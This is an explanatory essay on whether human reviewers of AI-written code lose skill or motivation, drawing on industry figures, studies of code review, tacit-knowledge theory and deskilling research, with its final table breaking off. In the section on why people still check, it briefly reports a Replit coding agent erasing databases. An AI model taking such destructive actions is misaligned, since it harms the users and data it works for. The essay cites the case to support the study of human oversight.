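# Deskilling, Motivation and the Human Review of AI-Generated Code

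## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program before it takes effect. For most of the practice's history, reviewers were programmers who regularly wrote similar code and recognised colleagues' mistakes partly from having made them. AI now writes much of the industry's new code, so many reviewers judge work they no longer do themselves. They may lose the skill of spotting faults once they stop writing code, and newcomers may never gain it. Research on deskilling deals with this loss of skill. Reviewers may also stop looking closely, however skilled they are. Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, deals with why people put effort into a task and might help predict which reviewers will keep checking carefully.

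### From a proposed change to a running program

Programmers keep a program's code in a repository, a shared store that also records every past change. Someone who wants to change the program edits a separate copy and then submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version after review. The pull request shows which lines were added or removed, usually with a short description and the results of automated tests. In a code review, someone reads the proposed change and decides whether to approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. Once the team merges and releases the change, it becomes part of the production code, the code that real users depend on.

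An online shop's team might want to let customers combine discount vouchers. The pull request might run to sixty lines in four files and pass every test. The reviewer's job is to notice if the code still lets a customer who presses the button twice spend the same voucher twice.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use such systems for professional work. They likewise define an agent as a system that plans and acts on its own, using tools, and exclude AI that only completes the line a programmer is typing. Programmers using autocomplete see the AI's suggestions a little at a time as they work, whereas an agent can deliver a finished change, and the person who asked for it may first see the code when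 reviewing it. The developers interviewed also oversaw their agents earlier, by setting limits before the work began, planning it jointly and watching it run. Code review comes last, when the work is done and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

### How much production code AI writes

AI writes most new code at the companies that build the leading models. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved all of it. The share had been 50% the previous fall and, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), 25% in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its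 coding agent in February 2025.

The shift extends beyond the AI laboratories. Snap has reported that AI generates at least 65% of its new code. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal targets at Meta for 65% of engineers in some teams to use AI to write more than three quarters of the code they commit. *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer with almost four decades of experience who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and has since shipped plenty of AI-written code.

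Nobody has a reliable figure for the AI share of code across the industry as a whole. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside two surveys. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed people who write code or manage those who do. The 979 who answered its question on code share estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and they expected 55% for 2026. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software, commissioned a survey of 200 American technology managers, 67% of whom put the AI share of their organisation's weekly output between 51% and 75%. The three figures cover different populations and use different definitions ("generated", "significantly assisted", "significantly refactored"), so their average would be meaningless. Both surveys also drew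 on people or firms already using AI, which presumably raises their figures.

Even within one company, the share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the average across the company's merged code was nearer 50%. Those numbers are out of date, but the gap between leading teams and the whole company is a good reason to read any such percentage with care.

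By the fall of 2026 Pichai had stopped using the measure. Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes him calling the percentage "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. He pointed instead to rollbacks, in which a team withdraws a change after releasing it, and reported that these had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. A falling rollback rate is good for users but is weak evidence about reviewers, because better code would lower the rate even if nobody reviewed it, and an unnoticed fault does not trigger a rollback.

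### Why people still check

Agents misread requests, lose track of context and fail to detect their own errors, and some of these mistakes do serious damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an agent made by the company Replit that erased databases. Automated tests catch some mistakes, but only in situations that someone thought to test. In the voucher example, the tests pass because no one anticipated the double click.

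A second AI can also review the code. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis of incidents on claude.ai, the company estimated that Claude would have found about one in three of the underlying bugs if it had reviewed every change. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the AI review would have caught some that people did not, but it would still have missed about two thirds. The analysis does not compare AI with human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught in time.

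Teams reviewed each other's code when people wrote all of it, so AI-generated code that is as good as a person's may still need human review. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code is now about as good as their own. Review also matters for accountability, because somebody has to answer for what a program does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although an ordinary coding tool would not usually count as one.

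It is less certain how long humans will keep checking the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read them. Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to only reviewing it, and review to become the bottleneck if they cannot keep pace. A firm in that position has an incentive to let reviewers read faster or to do without them.

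The kinds of people who review AI-generated code are also changing. Google now tells its cloud customers that every employee in every organisation can become a builder. A non-developer reviewer is someone without professional programming experience who must judge AI-generated code or its results, such as an accountant who has an agent write a payroll tool. Unlike an engineer, such a person has no reviewing skill to lose.

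### Deskilling, and skill that never forms

The idea of deskilling comes from the study of factory and office work. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave it its classic form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that a craftsman both plans a job and carries it out, but that under Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which timed and standardised factory tasks, managers took over the planning and left workers with simple operations that cheaper labour could perform. Machinery could widen this split between planning and doing. Skilled machinists had once worked out how to cut a part, but with numerically controlled machine tools, someone in an office prepared the instructions on tape and the employer needed only a person to tend the machine. Braverman's critics replied that he underrated the new skills that technical change creates and the power of workers to resist.

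Braverman wrote mainly about the deskilling of jobs, in which the work comes to need less skill and the employer can therefore pay less for it. In discussions of AI, deskilling usually means that people lose a skill because a machine has taken over the work that maintained it. This does the most harm where the job still requires the skill. The division of labour is also the reverse of the one Braverman described, since a coding agent takes over the execution and leaves the person to plan and judge. By his standards, that looks more like a promotion. The worry is that judgement depends on doing the execution, and that an engineer who has not repaired a broken program for two years becomes slower to see that one is broken.

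Failure to form means that a newcomer never acquires a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used, and let a randomly chosen half consult an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assistant group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, but all were newcomers to this library, so the lower scores do not reflect the loss of anything they once knew. The experiment is therefore evidence about failure to form. A claim that experienced reviewers are getting worse needs different evidence, such as measurements of the same people over time.

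The distinction matters in practice because someone whose skill has faded may remember having had it and may recover it with practice, while someone who never developed it has no earlier skill to recover and may not know what is missing.

Reviewers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses but has not written down and often cannot fully state. A long-serving engineer at the online shop might feel uneasy about the voucher change because of an old incident with double payments that no document mentions, and might need a minute to work out why.

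### Two ways to miss a fault

A reviewer can let a fault through by not looking carefully, or by looking carefully and not seeing it. Written as a product of two probabilities:

chance of catching a fault = chance of careful inspection × chance of recognising the fault when inspected

Review skill is the ability to recognise a fault in code when one looks at it carefully. Reviewers may lose this skill (deskilling) or never develop it (failure to form). Motivation directly affects inspection through engagement, which is the attention and effort a reviewer willingly gives to a review. Researchers can rarely observe engagement, so they tend to measure scrutiny, which is how closely a reviewer actually inspects a change. They judge scrutiny from comments, requests for revision and time spent.

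The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which ties motivation to three needs. Competence is the need to feel effective at what one does. Autonomy is the need to act from interest or from values one endorses, rather than merely under pressure. Relatedness is the need to care about other people and to matter to them. AI-heavy work can plausibly affect all three. One Anthropic employee remarked that on days when everything works, it is hard not to think "nothing I do matters". Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other and now ask of Claude.

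To see how inspection and recognition combine, suppose agents submit 100 faulty changes. If reviewers carefully inspect 60 of them and recognise the fault in half of those, they catch 30.

| Invented case | Inspected with care | Recognised when inspected | Caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Skill declines | 60% | 40% | 24 |
| Attention declines | 40% | 50% | 20 |
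| Both decline | 40% | 40% | 16 |

With both declines, the team catches little more than half the faults it caught before. Motivation alone has a limited effect, because reviewers who recognise only 40% of the faults they inspect will catch only 40 in 100 even if they inspect every change with perfect care. Training alone is also limited, because experts who recognise every fault they inspect but properly inspect only 40% of the faulty changes will miss the other 60%.

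Catches would fall from 30 to 20 if inspection dropped from 60% to 40%, or if inspection stayed at 60% and recognition dropped to a third. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell which happened. A debugging course might help in the second case but would do little in the first.

The model is crude. Real inspection comes in degrees, and a reviewer who skims will still sometimes catch a glaring error. The inspection rate is the share of *faulty* changes that reviewers inspect, so evidence that they skim more pull requests does not by itself show that they miss more faults. If they choose well which ones to skim, they may not miss any more than before. The model also ignores volume. If agents submit twice as many faulty changes and reviewers catch the same proportion, twice as many faults reach users.

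Its largest simplification is to treat the two factors as separate, when careful review also gives reviewers practice. Among the participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two had the assistant generate the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only pasted in what it produced averaged 39%. Six people who chose their own way of working are weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if people learn from close reading. In the invented example, suppose that after a year of inspecting only 40% of faulty changes, reviewers are so short of practice that they recognize 45% of the faults they inspect, down from 50%. The team then catches 18 faults in 100 instead of 20, even though motivation has not changed. Skill may also affect motivation, since a reviewer who looks hard and seldom finds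 anything has less reason to look hard the next time.

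## How a reviewer catches an error, and the unwritten knowledge this takes

Someone who inspects a faulty change carefully still has to notice what is wrong with it. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud as they worked through 25 real pull requests. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) did much the same with ten developers and 34 reviews at a multinational software company. The two studies broadly agree that a reviewer first works out what the change is for, then goes back and forth between understanding the code, judging it and deciding where to look next. Because these were real changes, nobody knew how many faults they contained, so the studies describe how competent people review but not how often they miss something.

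In an invented example, a coding agent has rewritten the part of a wholesaler's billing program that calculates the 19% tax. The new code works out the tax on each item, rounds it to the nearest cent and adds up the rounded amounts. An automated test bills one item priced at €0.99 before tax, checks that the tax is €0.19, and passes. The code is wrong for this firm, but a good programmer could easily approve it.

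### The steps of a review

Reviewers begin by working out what a change is for. In 21 of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, the reviewer used the title and description of the pull request, and in 11 the issue tracker, where a team records bugs and requests. In a fifth of the sessions, the reviewer had to look up other pull requests to understand the one under review. Knowing the author also helps. One developer in the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues saw that a change came from someone who had looked after the firmware test framework for years, and concluded that they wouldn't need to nag about tests. Another guessed what a change was about from knowing what its author had been doing lately. A reviewer can infer much less from an agent's name on a pull request. At the wholesaler, the request was to add 19% tax to invoices, and the description mentions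 rounding for each item. Both are accurate, but the reviewer can't learn from them how the firm normally rounds.

The reviewer uses the purpose to work out what the code should do. One reviewer read a title about a counter for lazy loads (data that a program fetches only when it needs them), guessed that the code would count them per request and log the total, and found that it did. Reviewers may also picture an ideal solution, though they will approve something less. These expectations come from general programming experience, talking to the author beforehand and knowing the system. For example, a reviewer who has dealt with the wholesaler's invoices expects the program to round the tax once, on the invoice total, while one who hasn't expects a 19% tax that is rounded to cents at some point.

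Reviewers then read the code, mostly from top to bottom when the change was small. With larger changes, they reviewed the easy files first, started at the core of the change and followed it outwards, or split the work into chunks. Part of reading is running the code in one's head, following a value through each line and working out the result. This takes knowledge of the programming language, and often more than that. A developer at the software company traced a change to a point where it seemed bound to crash, because it registered the same activity twice and the database was not meant to allow that. In four of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched, the reviewer also tested the change by hand.

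While reading, the reviewer keeps comparing the code with the expectation. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues liken this to the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced fire commanders make decisions. Commanders recognise a situation as typical, so they know what should happen next, and they look again when something does not fit. They rarely list and weigh their options. On this view, much of an experienced reviewer's advantage comes from remembering many cases. But the comparison is only as good as the expectation. The wholesaler's code does exactly what its description says, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong.

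Last, the reviewer has to decide what is missing, which is harder because there is nothing on the screen to react to. One developer asked what would happen if the team released a change as it stood, and predicted support tickets from people asking how it worked. In the tax example, the test suite has no invoice with several items.

| Items at €0.99 | Tax rounded per item | Tax rounded per invoice |
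|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.19 | €0.19 |
| 2 | €0.38 | €0.38 |
| 3 | €0.57 | €0.56 |
| 100 | €19.00 | €18.81 |

The exact tax on one item is €0.1881, so each rounding adds €0.0019. With two items, the excess is still under half a cent and both methods give the same total. With three, it reaches €0.0057 and the totals differ.

A reviewer who thought to try three items would find the discrepancy but would not know which figure was right, since both ways of rounding are sensible. To recognise €0.57 as a fault, the reviewer has to know that this firm rounds once per invoice, a rule that everyone in its accounts department follows but nobody has written down. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers cope with the difficulty of reviewing agents' code by treating test results as a guarantee of correctness. Here, both that habit and an hour of careful reading by someone who didn't know the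 rule would let the fault through.

### Language, codebase and business

In this example, "knowing how to code" covers at least three kinds of knowledge, and a reviewer can have one without the others. A reviewer who knows the language can check that the rounding function rounds to the nearest cent, and can question whether the program stores money in a form that cannot represent €0.99 exactly. One who knows this codebase might remember that the monthly tax report works from invoice totals and will now sometimes differ from the invoices by a cent. One who knows the business knows the rule itself. A reviewer who knew the codebase but not the rule might still catch the error by noticing the mismatch with the report and asking someone in accounts.

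A programmer takes language skill from job to job, but has to rebuild most of the other knowledge that reviewing requires. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that experienced programmers can need up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. Newcomers can read the code from the start, but they do not yet have a mental index of the patterns in that codebase and organisation. The explanation is plausible and follows from their model, though they did not test it.

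This also means a reviewer's knowledge can go out of date even if the reviewer forgets nothing. If agents rewrite half the billing program in a month, someone who knew it well before now knows the old version.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The invoice rule could have been written down, but nobody did so. *Tacit Knowing*, by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), describes knowledge that is harder to put into words. It starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". People can recognise a familiar face without being able to say how, and can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives a formula for the curve a cyclist must steer to correct a tilt, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, and remarks that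 nobody learns to ride from it.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing focal awareness of the thing one is attending to, such as a face, from subsidiary awareness of the clues one relies on to see it, such as the set of the eyes and mouth. People know these clues mainly through what they add up to, which is why they struggle to list them. Attending to the clues directly can even spoil the skill, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and cannot play. Learning to integrate the clues takes practice, often under a teacher. The medical students Polanyi describes struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and textbook symptoms are useless to them until they learn to apply them at the bedside.

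A reviewer may sense that a change is wrong before being able to say why. Polanyi was not writing about software, but he drew on experiments that fit this case. Psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock but could not identify the syllables that made them expect it. If a reviewer's unease arises in a similar way, it comes from past failures that the reviewer could not list on request, and asking for reasons may produce a weak justification for a sound suspicion. The suspicion can also be mistaken. Polanyi described scientific intuition as an ordinary skill of guessing, with a chance of guessing right, and a reviewer's hunch probably deserves about the same respect.

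He also held that written rules never fully replace tacit knowledge, because someone has to understand and apply them. Even if the wholesaler writes down "round tax once per invoice", a reviewer still has to see that the rule matters for a change to refunds, or for one that splits an order into two deliveries.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main result of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

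In Naur's view, programmers have a theory of their program that goes beyond its documentation. They can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. When someone requests a change, the programmers can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs. A reviewer who lacks this theory can confirm that a change works without noticing that it is in the wrong place.

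His most telling case involves a review. One group had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code and extensive written design discussion, and they could ask the original group for advice. In several major cases, they proposed additions that didn't use facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The original group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it ineffective.

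Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if people go on using it, and that nobody can re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He called this "strictly impossible", which is more than his evidence supports. In the compiler case, one of two that he lived through or heard about from people involved, good documentation failed to convey a design to one capable and motivated group. He argued that no documentation could ever do so, because seeing that one situation resembles another is like recognising a face or a tune, which no set of criteria captures. But software now learns to recognise faces from examples, without anybody stating the criteria. A coding agent that has read a program and its history might likewise form a usable theory of it that nobody could write out. That would help the agent produce better changes, but it would do little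 for a human reviewer who did not share the theory.

Developers have begun to write down more of what they know, because agents need it. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they could not do before. Some said they turn their own judgement into specifications and standards for agents to follow. The invoice rule would take one sentence in such a specification. The compiler's design would probably be harder to convey, since its authors had explained it at length and the newcomers still missed it. The survey records only what developers said, so it cannot show how much of their knowledge the written instructions capture. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers may become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge.

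The newcomers to the compiler could ask its original authors, but when an agent writes most of a program, no one may ever have held its theory.

### A theory drawn from what practitioners write

Programmers often complain about this in public. In July 2026, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used such complaints, along with more hopeful accounts, to develop a causal theory in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). They had first tried counting what happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub, but equally defensible analyses supported opposite conclusions. They decided that they needed to explain the causes before more counting would help.

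The researchers collected 38,709 public documents, about four fifths of them Reddit threads and the rest blog posts and articles. They used a language model to filter out those that were not really about code review, then drew a random sample of 3,100 from the remaining documents dated 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders attached short labels to the text, each with a supporting quotation. One coder read neutrally, one looked for ways AI might erode review, and one looked for ways AI might strengthen it. This produced 4,838 distinct labels. After an attempt to extract causal claims automatically yielded 15,029 shallow and overlapping statements, the researchers built the theory from the labels largely by hand.

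The finished theory has 26 constructs (factors such as review load, reviewer skill and code quality) and 67 relationships between them. Most of the relationships are claims that more of one factor raises or lowers another, and the direction of three is disputed. The theory includes no effect sizes. It is a record of what practitioners argue, and a claim that is popular on Reddit may still be false. Nobody has tested the theory as a whole, and Agarwal and colleagues call it proposed rather than validated. Their sources over-represent vocal early adopters, some of the writers had products to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents.

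It is still useful because it separates things that practitioners treat as one. The researchers began with a single factor, review rigor, but had to split it into depth, skill, effectiveness and efficiency because people were using the same words for different things. Their review depth is close to scrutiny, and their reviewer skill is close to review skill, so many of the claims can be sorted by whether they concern how carefully reviewers look at code or how well they can recognize errors in it.

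Surface plausibility, the clean and conventional look of AI-generated code, mostly affects how closely reviewers look. Practitioners report that reviewers are less wary of polished code and approve it faster because they give it less attention. Some add that polish also hides faults from reviewers who do look closely, because nothing odd in the surrounding code draws their eye to the mistake. The wholesaler's tax function, for example, might have sensible names, a helpful comment and a passing test.

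One sceptical practitioner described treating AI-generated code as the work of a very confident but only moderately competent junior, and reading each line like a puzzle. Agarwal and colleagues propose that sceptical reviewers inspect code more deeply, catch more errors and take longer. They suggest that polished output weakens scepticism, while seeing an agent give different answers on different runs strengthens it. If so, more consistent agents could make reviewers less wary even where the remaining faults are just as serious.

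Lost intent mainly makes errors harder to see. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "opacity" for code that arrives without a design rationale because no human author formed one. In their account, opacity slows reviewers, who must reconstruct the code's purpose, and reduces their motivation. Even at full effort they catch less, because they need to know the purpose to judge the code. This may overstate the loss, since somebody asked for the change and a reviewer can usually find out what that person wanted. But the request leaves many smaller choices open, such as where to round, and those may have no human author.

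According to Agarwal and colleagues, shallow review weakens later review in two ways. One is lost practice, which gets worse if reviewers also write less code. Experiments on skill loss are a better guide than opinions to whether this happens.

The other is through comprehension debt, the gap between the code a team has merged and the code its members understand. People who did not write a change can still form a mental model of it by reviewing it attentively. If they skim, the debt grows, and at the next review they understand less of the program around the change. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) draw on Naur in *Vibe-GUIDE* to argue that developers who accept changes without working out how they fit in miss the work through which programmers used to build their theory of a program. Agarwal and colleagues add that the debt can grow even when reviewers pay attention, because nobody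 acquires the detailed understanding if people concentrate on architecture and leave the individual lines to an AI reviewer.

The decline compounds only if poorer understanding also makes the next review shallower. That seems likely when time is short, because a reviewer who must first figure out the surrounding code has less time for the change. A reviewer who notices the gap in their understanding might instead slow down. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for an upward spiral, in which scepticism leads to deeper review and deeper review improves reviewers' skills.

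At the wholesaler, the problem could take a while to show. Suppose the reviewer approves the per-item rounding, and months later an agent writes the refund code to match. The next reviewer checks the refund code against the billing code and finds that they agree. A newcomer who tries to learn the firm's practice from its code will then learn the wrong rule.

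## How review skill fades or fails to form

Most people who review agents' code today learned to program before agents existed, and they can still draw on years of making mistakes and tracking them down. They may lose this skill once they stop writing code, which is called deskilling, and newcomers may never develop it. The evidence on newcomers is better, because an experimenter can teach people something new in an hour but would have to wait months or years for a practised engineer to forget.

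### When practised engineers stop writing code

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how skill fades under automation. It considers industrial plant operators who once controlled a process by hand and now watch a computer do it. An experienced operator brings the process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. This skill deteriorates without use, so someone who has only monitored for a long time may handle the plant like a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

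Bainbridge's points about knowledge carry over to code better than those about manual control. She wrote that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gave the example of a school subject ignored after passing the exam. People also develop the knowledge needed for unusual faults only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Programmers get this feedback constantly, because when a program crashes or gives a wrong answer, they have to find out why. A reviewer who approves a faulty change may never hear about it, particularly if an agent repairs the fault later.

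Reviewers still read code, which should keep some of their knowledge fresh. They are presumably most at risk of losing the skills they use least when reading, such as tracing a symptom back to its cause.

Some of what people lose when they monitor work instead of doing it comes back quickly. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who has not touched a billing program for a month may likewise review it badly on Monday and well by Wednesday. The engineer has lost context, but a test on Monday could easily make this look like lost skill.

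Bainbridge also doubted that people could properly check a computer installed because it made better decisions than they did. They could only judge whether its decisions looked acceptable. Code reviewers are better placed than her operators, since a proposed change waits until they have read it and they may know things about the business that the agent does not. Her "final irony" applies to them more directly. It is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because those systems rarely need human help.

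She was making an argument, however, and did not measure how fast anyone's skill faded. She reported a concern that former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a more direct case, a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. They studied accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Few engineers have gone nearly that long without writing code by hand.

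Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part both times. In the second round, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only one of six activities on which respondents reported spending more time on average, and only slightly more. No single activity changed significantly between the two rounds, but the balance shifted from creating software towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

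Vella and Blincoe's result for debugging may matter more for review skill than the one for writing code. Participants who answered both rounds gave debugging an average of 2.84 each time, on a scale where 3 meant no change. These engineers believed they had lost a lot of practice at writing code but little at debugging. At that time, however, the most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, whereas a coding agent that runs its own tests and fixes what fails also takes over much of the debugging. Vella and Blincoe also asked participants about their skills but did not report the answers in this paper.

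In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. Some feared losing their skills. The company describes a "paradox of supervision," in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by relying on it. One interviewee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely for important work.

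Another described how someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude can go straight to the problem, so the engineer never reads the rest and misses that learning. At the wholesaler, a reviewer may have learned from this kind of reading that the monthly tax report works from invoice totals.

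Other engineers were unconcerned. One said AI had accelerated their learning in some areas. Another admitted to "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills could come back if needed. A third objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before. A few compared the change to earlier ones, such as the arrival of languages that manage memory automatically. That reasoning works for skills that nobody needs any more, but not for review skill as long as people have to approve the code. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior, and said only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem.

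The survey reports the impressions of people who work for the company that makes the tool. Their answers were not anonymous, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Its description of the work is also out of date. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so its engineers have presumably had much less practice writing code since the survey.

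No study has measured whether experienced developers get worse at finding faults in code as they stop writing it. A convincing study would ask developers to find planted faults in programs, without AI and with plenty of time, then test the same developers again a year or two later. It would also need a comparison group of developers who kept writing code by hand, who are getting harder to find.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

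The best-known measurements of experts who have got used to AI come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then worked with the system on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

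Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went through the same months without AI, so something else that changed that winter may have contributed. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

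Even if AI caused the fall, it is unclear what the doctors had lost. It seems unlikely that after 28 years of experience they forgot what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have recognised adenomas as well as ever but searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to AI pointing them out. Scientific American quotes the researchers as saying that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. The equivalent in code review would be reviewers inspecting code less thoroughly.

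van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors reallocate their skill. With AI watching each frame, they might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and on deciding what to do about a growth. The letter accepts that this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Another letter, which Levartovsky and Kopylov published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, cites an eye-tracking study in which AI assistance reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled over the image. In their reply, three authors of the original study called it hypothesis-generating and said that trials should establish whether the effect was genuine. There is contrary evidence as well. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,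 treats results by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal.

Colonoscopy is only a loose comparison for programming. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and the AI took over part of the work of spotting abnormalities. An engineer who stops writing code loses practice at writing it but still has to look for faults. Colonoscopy is a closer match for a reviewer who comes to rely on a second AI to flag faults and then has to work without it.

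*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had been using it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it gained nothing on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors in the control group. Autor and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

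### Learning a new library with and without AI

The most direct evidence about programmers learning something new comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which participants had to learn Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program works on other tasks while one task is waiting, for example for data to arrive. Some faults in such code are easy to overlook. If a programmer calls a function but leaves out the instruction to wait for it, the function never runs.

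After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow but asked them to work as fast as they could.

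In Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. (The paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, so these averages are probably a little off.) The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. A gap this large would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

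The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. This breakdown was exploratory, and the 14-question quiz had few questions of each type, but the screen recordings suggest a reason. Both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. More of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio itself, and those participants had to work out what had gone wrong. If the same happens at work, a reviewer could learn to follow what a change does without learning to see why it will fail.

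Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
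| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
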